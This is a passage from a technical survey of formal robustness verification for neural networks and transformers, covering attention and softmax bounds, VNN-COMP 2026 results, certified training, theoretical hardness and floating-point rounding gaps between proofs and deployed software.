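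The number of polynomial terms multiplies with every product, so the method can't continue unchanged through many layers. For later layers, Zhang, Huang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a linear approximation. They estimate the approximation's error from random samples and enlarge that estimate by a safety factor, so the results for those layers are not fully proved.

### Softmax

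Splitting softmax into separate steps loses the constraint that attention weights sum to one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose weights lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the weights must sum to one, and the first and third are at least 0.5 and 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3. The first token therefore leads the second by at least 0.2.

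*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds softmax as a single function of all the scores. Its lower bounds curve upwards and its upper bounds curve downwards, so their tangent planes are valid linear bounds. On three self-attention networks that classify handwritten digits, the verifier proved significantly more of 500 test images robust with these planes than with earlier linear bounds.

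Better softmax bounds can be combined with tuned planes for products, because the two reduce different errors. On a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, Liu and colleagues found that the softmax bounds raised the proved margin between the labels by 1.2% on average, tuned planes raised it by 0.5%, and the two together raised it by 1.6%. These gains are small, so large improvements in the certified radius on a few deep models are not a reason to expect the same on a typical shallow one.

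For one version of the problem, the exact answer is easy to compute. Suppose the verifier knows a range for each score and a fixed number $v_j$ for each token, and wants the largest possible weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Raising a token's score increases the average if the token's number $v_j$ is above the current average, and decreases it if $v_j$ is below. At the maximum, every token with $v_j$ above the average must therefore have its highest score, and every token with $v_j$ below it must have its lowest. The verifier sorts the tokens by $v_j$ and tries each cut-off. With 128 tokens, it tries 129 cut-offs instead of $2^{128}$ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

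Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, built this calculation into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that split an image of a handwritten digit into 16 patches, each treated as a token. On a model that only tells 0 from 1, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new verifier certified 77.8%. On a model for all ten digits, with the same limit on pixel changes, the rates were 0.1% and 1.2%. Loose softmax bounds were therefore the main obstacle on the two-digit task, but something else prevents most proofs on the ten-digit task.

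Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no sound method can give a tighter bound using only the range of each score and the fixed numbers. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores depend on one another or how a token's score relates to its value.

### Attention weights times values

The value that a head reads from a token usually changes along with the score, because both come from the same vector. Consider a head that attends to two tokens. One is fixed, with score 0 and value 0. The other has score $t$ and value $1 - t$, where $t$ varies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The head's output is the attention weight times the value,

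$$\frac{e^t}{1 + e^t}\,(1 - t),$$

which is at most 0.57, at $t = -0.5$. The largest attention weight is 0.62 and the largest value is 1.5. A verifier that bounds the two separately multiplies them and gets 0.93, even though the largest weight occurs at $t = 0.5$ and the largest value at $t = -0.5$. An exact treatment of softmax doesn't help here, since both ranges are already exact.

Bounding the product of the attention weight and the value between planes recovers some of the lost precision, because the planes keep both factors as functions of the input. But the verifier first replaces the weight with linear bounds, and the error from that step adds to the error from the planes.

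Even if only one word of the input changes, attention spreads the change to other positions, so Huang and colleagues note that the verifier has to treat every position as perturbed from the second layer on. In a model that generates text, this applies only to the changed position and those after it.

### Layer normalization

For a vector with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, layer normalization first computes

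$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the mean is linear and causes no error. Dividing by $\sigma$ is harder because computing $\sigma$ involves squaring every entry and taking a square root. The verifier then has to multiply $x_i - \mu$ by $1/\sigma$, which also varies. If its only bounds on $\sigma$ are 0.1 and 2, then $1/\sigma$ ranges from 0.5 to 10.

Some researchers avoid the difficulty of bounding layer normalization by changing the model. The one- to six-layer classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested leave out the division by the standard deviation. The certificates are valid for those networks, but the running times and certified radii may not carry over to models that use full layer normalization.

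A simple argument limits the output of the full operation whatever the input. After normalization the entries add up to 0 and their squares add up to $d$. If one entry is $z$, the others add up to $-z$, so their squares add up to at least $z^2/(d-1)$. Hence

$$z^2 + \frac{z^2}{d-1} \le d, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad |z| \le \sqrt{d - 1}.$$

Zhang, Huang and colleagues use this limit to keep errors from growing without bound as they pass from layer to layer. For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, the limit is about 27.7. The typical size of an entry is only about 1, so the limit is seldom enough to prove much by itself.

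Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculated how much looser a verifier's bound becomes when it bounds the entries one at a time. If a token moves within a ball of radius $\rho$, the part of the variance that is quadratic in the change is at most $\rho^2/d$. The square of any single entry can be almost $\rho^2$, so a verifier that treats the squares separately allows each of them that much, and averaging them gives a bound of $(d-1)\rho^2/d$. This is too large by a factor of $d - 1$, or 767 for GPT-2 small. Tuning the slopes of the linear bounds doesn't remove the excess, because it comes from adding maxima that can't occur together.

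### How hard a single head is

The methods above bound one operation after another, whereas Ataei treats an entire attention head as one optimization problem. With the head's weights fixed and each token it reads allowed to vary within a ball or a box, Ataei bounds the head's output along a chosen direction, for example its direct contribution to the difference between two words' scores.

Finding the exact maximum of an attention head's output over boxes is NP-hard if the query and a key both vary. This holds even with two tokens, fixed values and no MLP. The difficulty grows with the number of coordinates. Ataei's proof starts from the maximum-cut problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each corner of the boxes sets every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, which represents a division into two groups. The query-key score is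 highest at the corner that represents the best division. The head's output rises with the score, so an algorithm that found the maximum output quickly would also solve maximum cut quickly.

Approximate bounds can also be hard to compute. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no efficient verifier can return, for every such head, an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's full range. The theorem concerns boxes, and Ataei leaves the question open for balls with several keys.

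The problem becomes easy if the query is fixed, meaning that the token at the reading position doesn't change while the others do. Let $h_j$ be the value of token $j$ along the chosen direction. The output is the weighted average of the $h_j$, and it exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximize each term separately and add the results. It then searches for the $\lambda$ at which the total is zero, and this $\lambda$ is the exact worst case. For a head of GPT-2 small, this took a median of 0.13 seconds. The calculation also produces an input that reaches the worst case, so it serves as both an attack and a proof.

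The same idea works when each token can be replaced by any candidate from a list. If each of 20 tokens has ten candidates, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, but the verifier only needs to solve one fixed-query problem for each of the ten candidates at the reading position. This requires the tokens to vary independently, as they do in the first layer. In later layers they don't, because changing one word also alters the vectors at other positions.

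### A bound with a known error

When the query varies over balls or boxes, Ataei constructs an upper bound using conic programming, a form of convex optimization that solvers can handle efficiently. The program adds variables for the difficult products, which are query change times key change and attention weight times token change. It arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. This preserves the link between where a head attends and what it reads there, which was missing in the example with 0.57 and 0.93.

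The program bounds the exponential in softmax from below by the exponential itself, and from above by the straight line joining its values at the ends of its input interval. If the logarithm of an attention weight varies over an interval of width $w$, the error of this line is at most $w^2/8$ times the largest value of the weight.

Ataei proves that the resulting bound $r$ and the true worst case $p^*$ satisfy

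$$0 \le r - p^* \le K\rho^2$$

for small enough $\rho$, where $\rho$ is the perturbation radius and $K$ is a number that one can compute from the head and its tokens. If the radius is halved, the limit on the error falls to a quarter. The output itself moves roughly in proportion to $\rho$, so the error becomes negligible beside the movement as the radius shrinks. Earlier verifiers for attention came with no such guarantee, and a user who got a weak bound couldn't tell whether the model was fragile or the method was loose. Ataei also shows that the error of this program really is quadratic in some cases, so a better analysis could not improve the order.

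The experiments cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. The table shows the median error for heads attending to five tokens, as a fraction of how far the output can move. The radius is a fraction of the length of each token's vector.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
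| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic bound was tighter than CROWN's in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. CROWN used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues here, so the difference comes from other sources. The errors are exact for a fixed query, but for a varying query they are measured relative to the worst input a search found, which may fall short of the true worst case. As predicted, the conic bound's error grew almost exactly with the square of the radius, with a measured exponent of 2.04.

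CROWN's error also grew at about this rate or somewhat faster, and it started higher. But CROWN is far quicker, taking 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, while the conic bound took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. For a head with 13 input tokens and a varying query, the conic bound's median solving time rose to 382 seconds.

The radii are small because GPT-2's attention is very sensitive. The quadratic guarantee is most useful for changes of less than about 0.4% of a token's length. At 1%, the conic bound has a median error of 13.5% when heads reading 9 and 13 tokens are included. Splitting the range of a score into two cases, as in branch and bound, reduces this error. On one prompt, 24 solver runs per head cut the median error at the 1% radius from 8.7% to 2.0%.

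The conic method certifies single attention heads, not the output of GPT-2 small or any other whole model. It perturbs the normalized vectors that a head reads, so the certificate does not cover how earlier layers carry a change in the prompt to those vectors, or what later layers do with the head's output.

Carrying such bounds through many layers remains an unsolved problem, and one of Ataei's experiments indicates how much precision can be lost. Ataei perturbs one token at the input of a block and tracks the nonlinear part of the block's effect on a head in the next block. In theory, bounding each operation separately overstates the maximum of this nonlinear part by a median factor of 140, with individual cases ranging from 33 to 722. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than the theory predicted.

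## How large a model current verifiers can handle

The best guide to what verifiers can handle is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organizers run every tool on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. In July 2026 the strongest tool settled 94% of the problems in the main track, and the largest network had 138 million parameters. But the benchmark designed to test transformers uses networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the best credible result on it was 123 proofs in 200 attempts.

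### How the competition works

An instance is a network, a specification and a time limit. In a typical instance, a verifier has 100 seconds to determine whether an image classifier gives one photograph the same label under every permitted change to its pixels. Related instances form a benchmark. The time limits in a benchmark can usually total at most six hours, so its proposers can choose a few instances with long limits or many with short ones.

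The organizers add up each tool's points for right and wrong verdicts on each benchmark, then rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. This prevents one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, from dominating the result. But a score of 100 shows only that no other tool did better. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding 36 counterexamples, although no tool proved any property.

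Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for 13 tools on the 24 benchmarks of the main track, where the highest possible score is 2,400. These are the top five:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
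| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came within 3% of a verifier that a large team has developed for years. Another entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, so most of the proofs in the table needed more than one pass of bound propagation.

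α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among seven tools. Scores from different years aren't comparable, because the set of benchmarks changes and each score depends on how well the best tool did.

### The vision transformer benchmark

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The α,β-CROWN developers proposed a benchmark with two such networks, which sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs. One network has two layers and uses four large patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 smaller ones. Both have three attention heads per layer and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They label 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly.

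The developers deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow, and they replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, so it is a linear operation that a verifier can bound without error. A good result on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can handle transformers with ordinary layer normalization.

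The specification lets every colour value change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale, and requires the label to stay correct. The developers discarded images for which a strong attack found a counterexample and images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The results are therefore success rates on the harder cases and do not show what share of all photographs a verifier could certify.

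α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. The official winner was a tool called ACT, from the University of New South Wales, with 200 out of 200. It returned each verdict in about one second, including verdicts on 77 images that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds.

There is good reason to doubt ACT's result. On a benchmark of convolutional networks, which are easier to bound than transformers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organizers also recorded ten wrong verdicts from ACT on other benchmarks. They had almost no way to catch errors on the vision transformers, because the developers had removed every image with a known counterexample. A program that printed "proved" for every instance would have received the same score. ACT's verdicts may all be true, since the attack had found no counterexample for any of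 the remaining images, but the competition gives no evidence that ACT computed valid bounds.

The more believable figure is 123 out of 200, or 61.5%. Zhou and colleagues reached 61% in 2025 on a vision transformer of this size, so there is little sign of progress within the year.

### Why parameter count misleads

Some networks in the competition are a thousand times larger than these transformers, yet verifiers handle them more easily. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, most in under half a minute each and three in about 18 minutes each.

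The specifications for VGG-16 range from a change to a single pixel to a change to all 150,528 input values, though the parameter count is the same for all of them. A change to one pixel affects only a three-by-three patch of positions in the first layer's output, and the verifier can compute everything outside that patch exactly. The change spreads in later layers, but most neurons in the early layers never vary.

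A clearer case from the competition is an image generator that takes a distance and four random numbers and draws the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance while all five inputs vary within small ranges. The largest version has 68 million parameters, and some versions include a vision transformer. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 instances.

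With five inputs, a verifier can use branch and bound on the input ranges, because halving each range gives only $2^5 = 32$ smaller boxes. Halving each range for a photograph with 3,072 inputs would give $2^{3072}$ boxes, or about $10^{925}$, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead.

The table compares several benchmarks. The last column shows how many instances α,β-CROWN proved, refuted with a counterexample, and left open.

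| Network | Parameters | Free inputs | Property | Proved / refuted / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same label across a box of sentence vectors | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice in a range of situations | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label for a small change to every pixel | 123 / 0 / 77 |
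| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same label for a small change to every pixel | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Output stays above or below a number | 20 / 12 / 0 |
| Image generator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Picture matches the requested distance | 8 / 12 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | Same label for a change to some or all pixels | 18 / 0 / 0 |

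A verifier's success depends on the model's architecture as well as the number of free inputs. The TinyImageNet classifier is a convolutional network with about 50 times as many parameters as the vision transformers and three times as many free inputs, yet α,β-CROWN left a much smaller share of its instances unresolved. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks filter their images differently, but the result is consistent with how much precision verifiers lose in attention.

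The proofs about the sentence classifiers do not cover the transformer that processes the sentences. That transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector before verification begins. The verifier works only on a small classifier that takes the result as input and has 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning, such as versions with typing errors or different wording, and drew the smallest box that contains all their vectors. The proof covers every point in that box, but it does not guarantee that Sentence-BERT will place other paraphrases inside it. For these small networks, 61% of the properties were false.

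The largest language models in the work of Wadhwa and colleagues have 70 billion parameters, about 900,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill 140 gigabytes, while the graphics card that most teams chose for the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. The largest open-weight models are bigger still. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

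Carrying useful bounds through many layers of attention is a bigger obstacle than the number of free inputs. In GPT-2 small, each token's embedding has 768 numbers, so a ten-token prompt with every embedding free to vary has 7,680 free inputs, fewer than the TinyImageNet classifier. Zhang, Huang and colleagues check the final output of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, but they again estimate some errors from samples, so their results are not strict proofs.

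### Training networks to be easier to verify

A verifier's success also depends on how the network was trained. The developers of the TinyImageNet classifier in the table used CROWN's bounds during training. This is called certified training, and it adjusts the weights to make a verifier's bounds tight.

The most common version uses interval arithmetic, which is loose but fast enough to repeat at every training step. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog". Over all permitted changes to the picture, interval arithmetic puts the first score in $[1.0, 3.0]$ and the second in $[0.5, 2.5]$. Ordinary training reduces the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct label. For two labels this is

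$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{1.5 - 2.0}\right) \approx 0.47.$$

The interval-bound loss takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for the wrong one:

$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{2.5 - 1.0}\right) \approx 1.70.$$

There may be no actual picture that produces this pair of scores. But training can reduce the loss by narrowing the intervals, which makes the network easier to verify.

The price is accuracy, because weights that keep the intervals narrow leave the network less freedom to fit the data. Recent methods therefore mix two losses,

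$$L = (1 - \kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{interval}}, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1,$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the most damaging picture that an attack can find. The attack loss is usually too low, since the attack can miss the worst picture, and the interval loss is too high. One of the two vision transformers in the competition also had an interval loss in its training, with a weight of only 0.01.

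Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six convolutional networks that represent the state of the art in certified training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the label. The time limit was 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 images per network.

| Data and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
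|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary training produces CIFAR-10 classifiers with over 95% accuracy, but usually with larger networks than these, so certified training isn't the only cause of the lower accuracy. The table allows a cleaner comparison using the standard network alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images falls by 26 percentage points when the permitted change grows from 2/255 to 8/255. With a guarantee over the larger region, the classifier mislabels more than 40% of unaltered images.

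At 2/255, the wide network has higher accuracy than the standard network but lower certified accuracy. This may be because the verifier timed out more often on the larger network, not because that network is less robust. If every property that timed out were true, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN ran for the equivalent of 35 days on instances it never settled.

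Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, made a benchmark of 60 instances from these networks and deliberately included some hard ones. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33. Kaulen argues that better training is of limited use if nobody can compute the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

### Theoretical limits for transformers

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) addresses whether a better verifier could handle every transformer. It studies transformers that read a text once and either accept or reject it. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Verification problems often take this form. Suppose a filter should accept a message only if a certain keyword is always followed by a value. A counterexample is an accepted message that breaks this rule, so a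 proof must show that none exists.

Satisfiability, the question of whether a transformer accepts any input at all, has been proved undecidable for a class of expressive transformers. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every transformer in the class. These transformers calculate with exact numbers and read texts of any length. Each position's embedding contains its exact position number, and attention puts all its weight on the positions with the highest score. Such a transformer can check whether a text describes a valid arrangement of tiles under given matching rules, and no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether such an arrangement exists. Satisfiability remains undecidable even if the number of bits per calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

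Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, and accept texts only up to a maximum length. Either restriction makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard.

When texts have a maximum length $n$, the difficulty depends on how $n$ is written, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem statement. One million takes 20 digits in binary but a million strokes as a tally. If $n$ is written as a tally, the problem is NP-complete for the expressive class, like the verification of ReLU networks. If $n$ is written in binary, the texts to check can be exponentially longer than the statement, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no efficient algorithm, even if P = NP.

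Sälzer and colleagues showed that satisfiability is decidable but again NEXPTIME-hard for transformers that use fixed-width numbers and have no maximum input length. They conclude that sound, complete and fully automatic reasoning about such transformers is intractable in practice.

These theorems rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every transformer in a whole class, but they allow a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", as the bound-propagation methods for attention do. As with ReLU networks, worst-case hardness doesn't show that any particular trained model is hard to verify, because training may have given the model a structure that allows a fast proof.

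Verifiers can solve many instances of a problem that is hard in theory, as one of the competition's benchmarks shows. It consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT to prove that verifying ReLU networks is hard. The largest formulas have 100 variables, which allow about $10^{30}$ assignments of true and false. Four tools settled all 100 instances, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds per instance.

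Another benchmark mixes original networks with versions rewritten by ReluSplitter, which increases the number of unstable ReLUs without changing the function a network computes. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances, PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how its weights represent the function, which can't be determined from its parameter count or a worst-case theorem.

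## Gaps between a proof and the software that runs

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. The program that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. A proof can therefore be correct for the function while the program violates the specification on some input.

### Rounding and the order of addition

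The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, but not the next one, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. As a result, the order of addition matters:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

The discrepancy also depends on precision. In the 64-bit format, both expressions give 1, and the discrepancy appears only at $2^{53}$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for neural networks, it already appears at $256 + 1$, which gives 256.

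Every neuron adds up many products, and programmers seldom choose the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On some systems it changes between runs.

The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can break an exact property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of softsign, the activation function $x/(1 + |x|)$. In real arithmetic it never decreases as $x$ grows, but a 32-bit program returns 0.9375 for $x = 15$ and 0.93749994 for an input about 0.000003 larger.

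### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds always contain the exact real-number output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Careful verifiers already round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, but this ensures only theoretical soundness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't ensure practical soundness either, because the deployed program still rounds.

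Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$. In that order, every step is exact, and interval arithmetic returns $[2, 2]$. If the deployed program starts from $2^{24}$, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0, which lies outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the program's own precision, rounding and order of operations. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or varies. CROWN and zonotope methods have the same weakness, because on a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something slightly looser. A verifier could in principle search for the worst order, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

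They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. They added a small component whose output depends on the precision or the order of addition. The component stays inactive in some computing environments and makes the network mislabel almost every image in others. One of these networks, run on a GPU with PyTorch, had 0.11% accuracy on images processed one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

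A practically sound verifier would certify no image on such a network. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers considered theoretically sound. All eight failed on the network that depends on precision and on the hardest of three networks that depend on order. All eight gave the right result on the easiest of the three. On the remaining one, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, MIPVerify and MN-BaB failed, while DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono succeeded. Szász and colleagues attribute these successes to luck, such as a looser method happening to produce an interval wide enough to include the bad output.

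The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, so the failures on it concern a possible order of addition that nobody observed.

### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues sabotaged their networks on purpose. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked at ordinary networks as well. The target was a robustness certifier by Tobler and colleagues, who had formally verified its code and made it compute in exact fractions. It relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number that limits how fast the margin between two labels can change as the input moves. If the winning label leads another by a margin $m$, and the input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the label cannot lose to that other label as long as

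$$m > L\varepsilon.$$

The certifier makes this check for every competing label. Its estimate of $L$ is deliberately high, but this does not always make up for the rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for three networks trained in the usual way, though only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the radii people normally use for these networks, 0.14 to 0.3, a search over the certified test images found none, and most images pass the check by far more than the rounding error.

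That is reassuring for 32-bit image classifiers but less so for large language models, which companies usually run in 16 bits or fewer. When Murray ran the same three networks in 16 bits, false certificates appeared at radii from $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$, thousands of times larger than in 32 bits.

Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added large constants to one layer of the digit classifier and cancelled them in the next. In real arithmetic the change has almost no effect, but it magnifies the rounding error about a million times. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the same trick produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. A proof in real arithmetic is therefore weak protection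 for anyone using a model from a supplier they don't trust.

### Wrong verdicts in the competition

Rounding also caused trouble in VNN-COMP 2025, where Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one requiring a counterexample to break the property on the organizers' machine with no tolerance, and the other allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The table shows how many main-track verdicts they counted as wrong or unsupported.

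| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The numbers rise because the tolerance admits more counterexamples, and each new one can contradict another tool's proof. For NeuralSAT and CORA, the whole increase comes from one benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (2024). *SoundnessBench* trains small networks to contain known counterexamples that standard attacks miss, so a verifier that returns "proved" on such an instance has made an error. It can therefore catch false proofs that would go unnoticed on a benchmark without known counterexamples, such as the one for vision transformers. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

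In the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT returned "proved" on 12 of the benchmark's 50 instances, and CORA did so on 18. When scoring without the tolerance, the organizers gave both tools credit for these proofs. They also gave α,β-CROWN credit for counterexamples to all 50 instances, although a property can't be both true and false. The lower figures in the table therefore probably understate the number of errors.

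For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software in which they replay each counterexample. A counterexample that misses by less than $10^{-4}$ still earns points, but it no longer overturns another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. On the 2026 version of *SoundnessBench*, NeuralSAT had eight wrong or unsupported verdicts and α,β-CROWN had one, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT had another 86 on the small sentence classifiers. The basic tool SuperSimple had 14 on the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, whose answers were known in advance. The counts don't separate rounding errors from ordinary programming mistakes, but either can mislead a user who relies on the verdict.

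### Bounds that include rounding error

One remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the output and demand a larger margin. Suppose rounding changes the margin by at most $D$ at every input in the region. The computed margin at the original input may be too high by $D$, and the computed margin at a neighbouring input may be too low by $D$. A simple safe check is therefore

$$m > L\varepsilon + 2D.$$

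A larger Lipschitz constant could not account for rounding error, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray's certifier computes a bound of this kind layer by layer and also rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted.

Accounting for rounding noticeably reduced the share of test images that were both correctly labelled and certified only for CIFAR-10, and using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network recovered most of that loss. The check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks at 32 bits and was more than ten times slower.

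These were fully connected networks for small images and tabular physics data. Lipschitz certification without rounding has reached models with billions of parameters, but Murray's theory requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding. ReLU meets this requirement, but the exponential in softmax doesn't, so the theory doesn't yet cover attention.

An operator can also make the deployed program easier to verify by fixing its precision and order of operations, so that bound propagation can follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled whole numbers and has a bounded rounding error. Both options restrict how the operator can use the hardware, and a service that groups requests into batches of varying size would run somewhat slower with a fixed order.

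### Verifying the code itself

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself rather than the mathematical function, using tools built for ordinary software, which already model floating-point numbers bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 small C programs for which they already knew the right answers. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

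On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. No tool could reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some of the difficulty comes from functions such as tanh, whose exact rounding depends on the mathematical library, but giving the tools explicit code for these functions barely helped.

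One transformer layer of GPT-2 small has about 7 million weights, roughly 40 times as many as the largest network in this test. The test programs are also written in plain C, which is simpler than the parallel GPU code that runs a real language model.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes with nothing to check, so the user has to trust tens of thousands of lines of verifier code. A proof-producing verifier also outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check.

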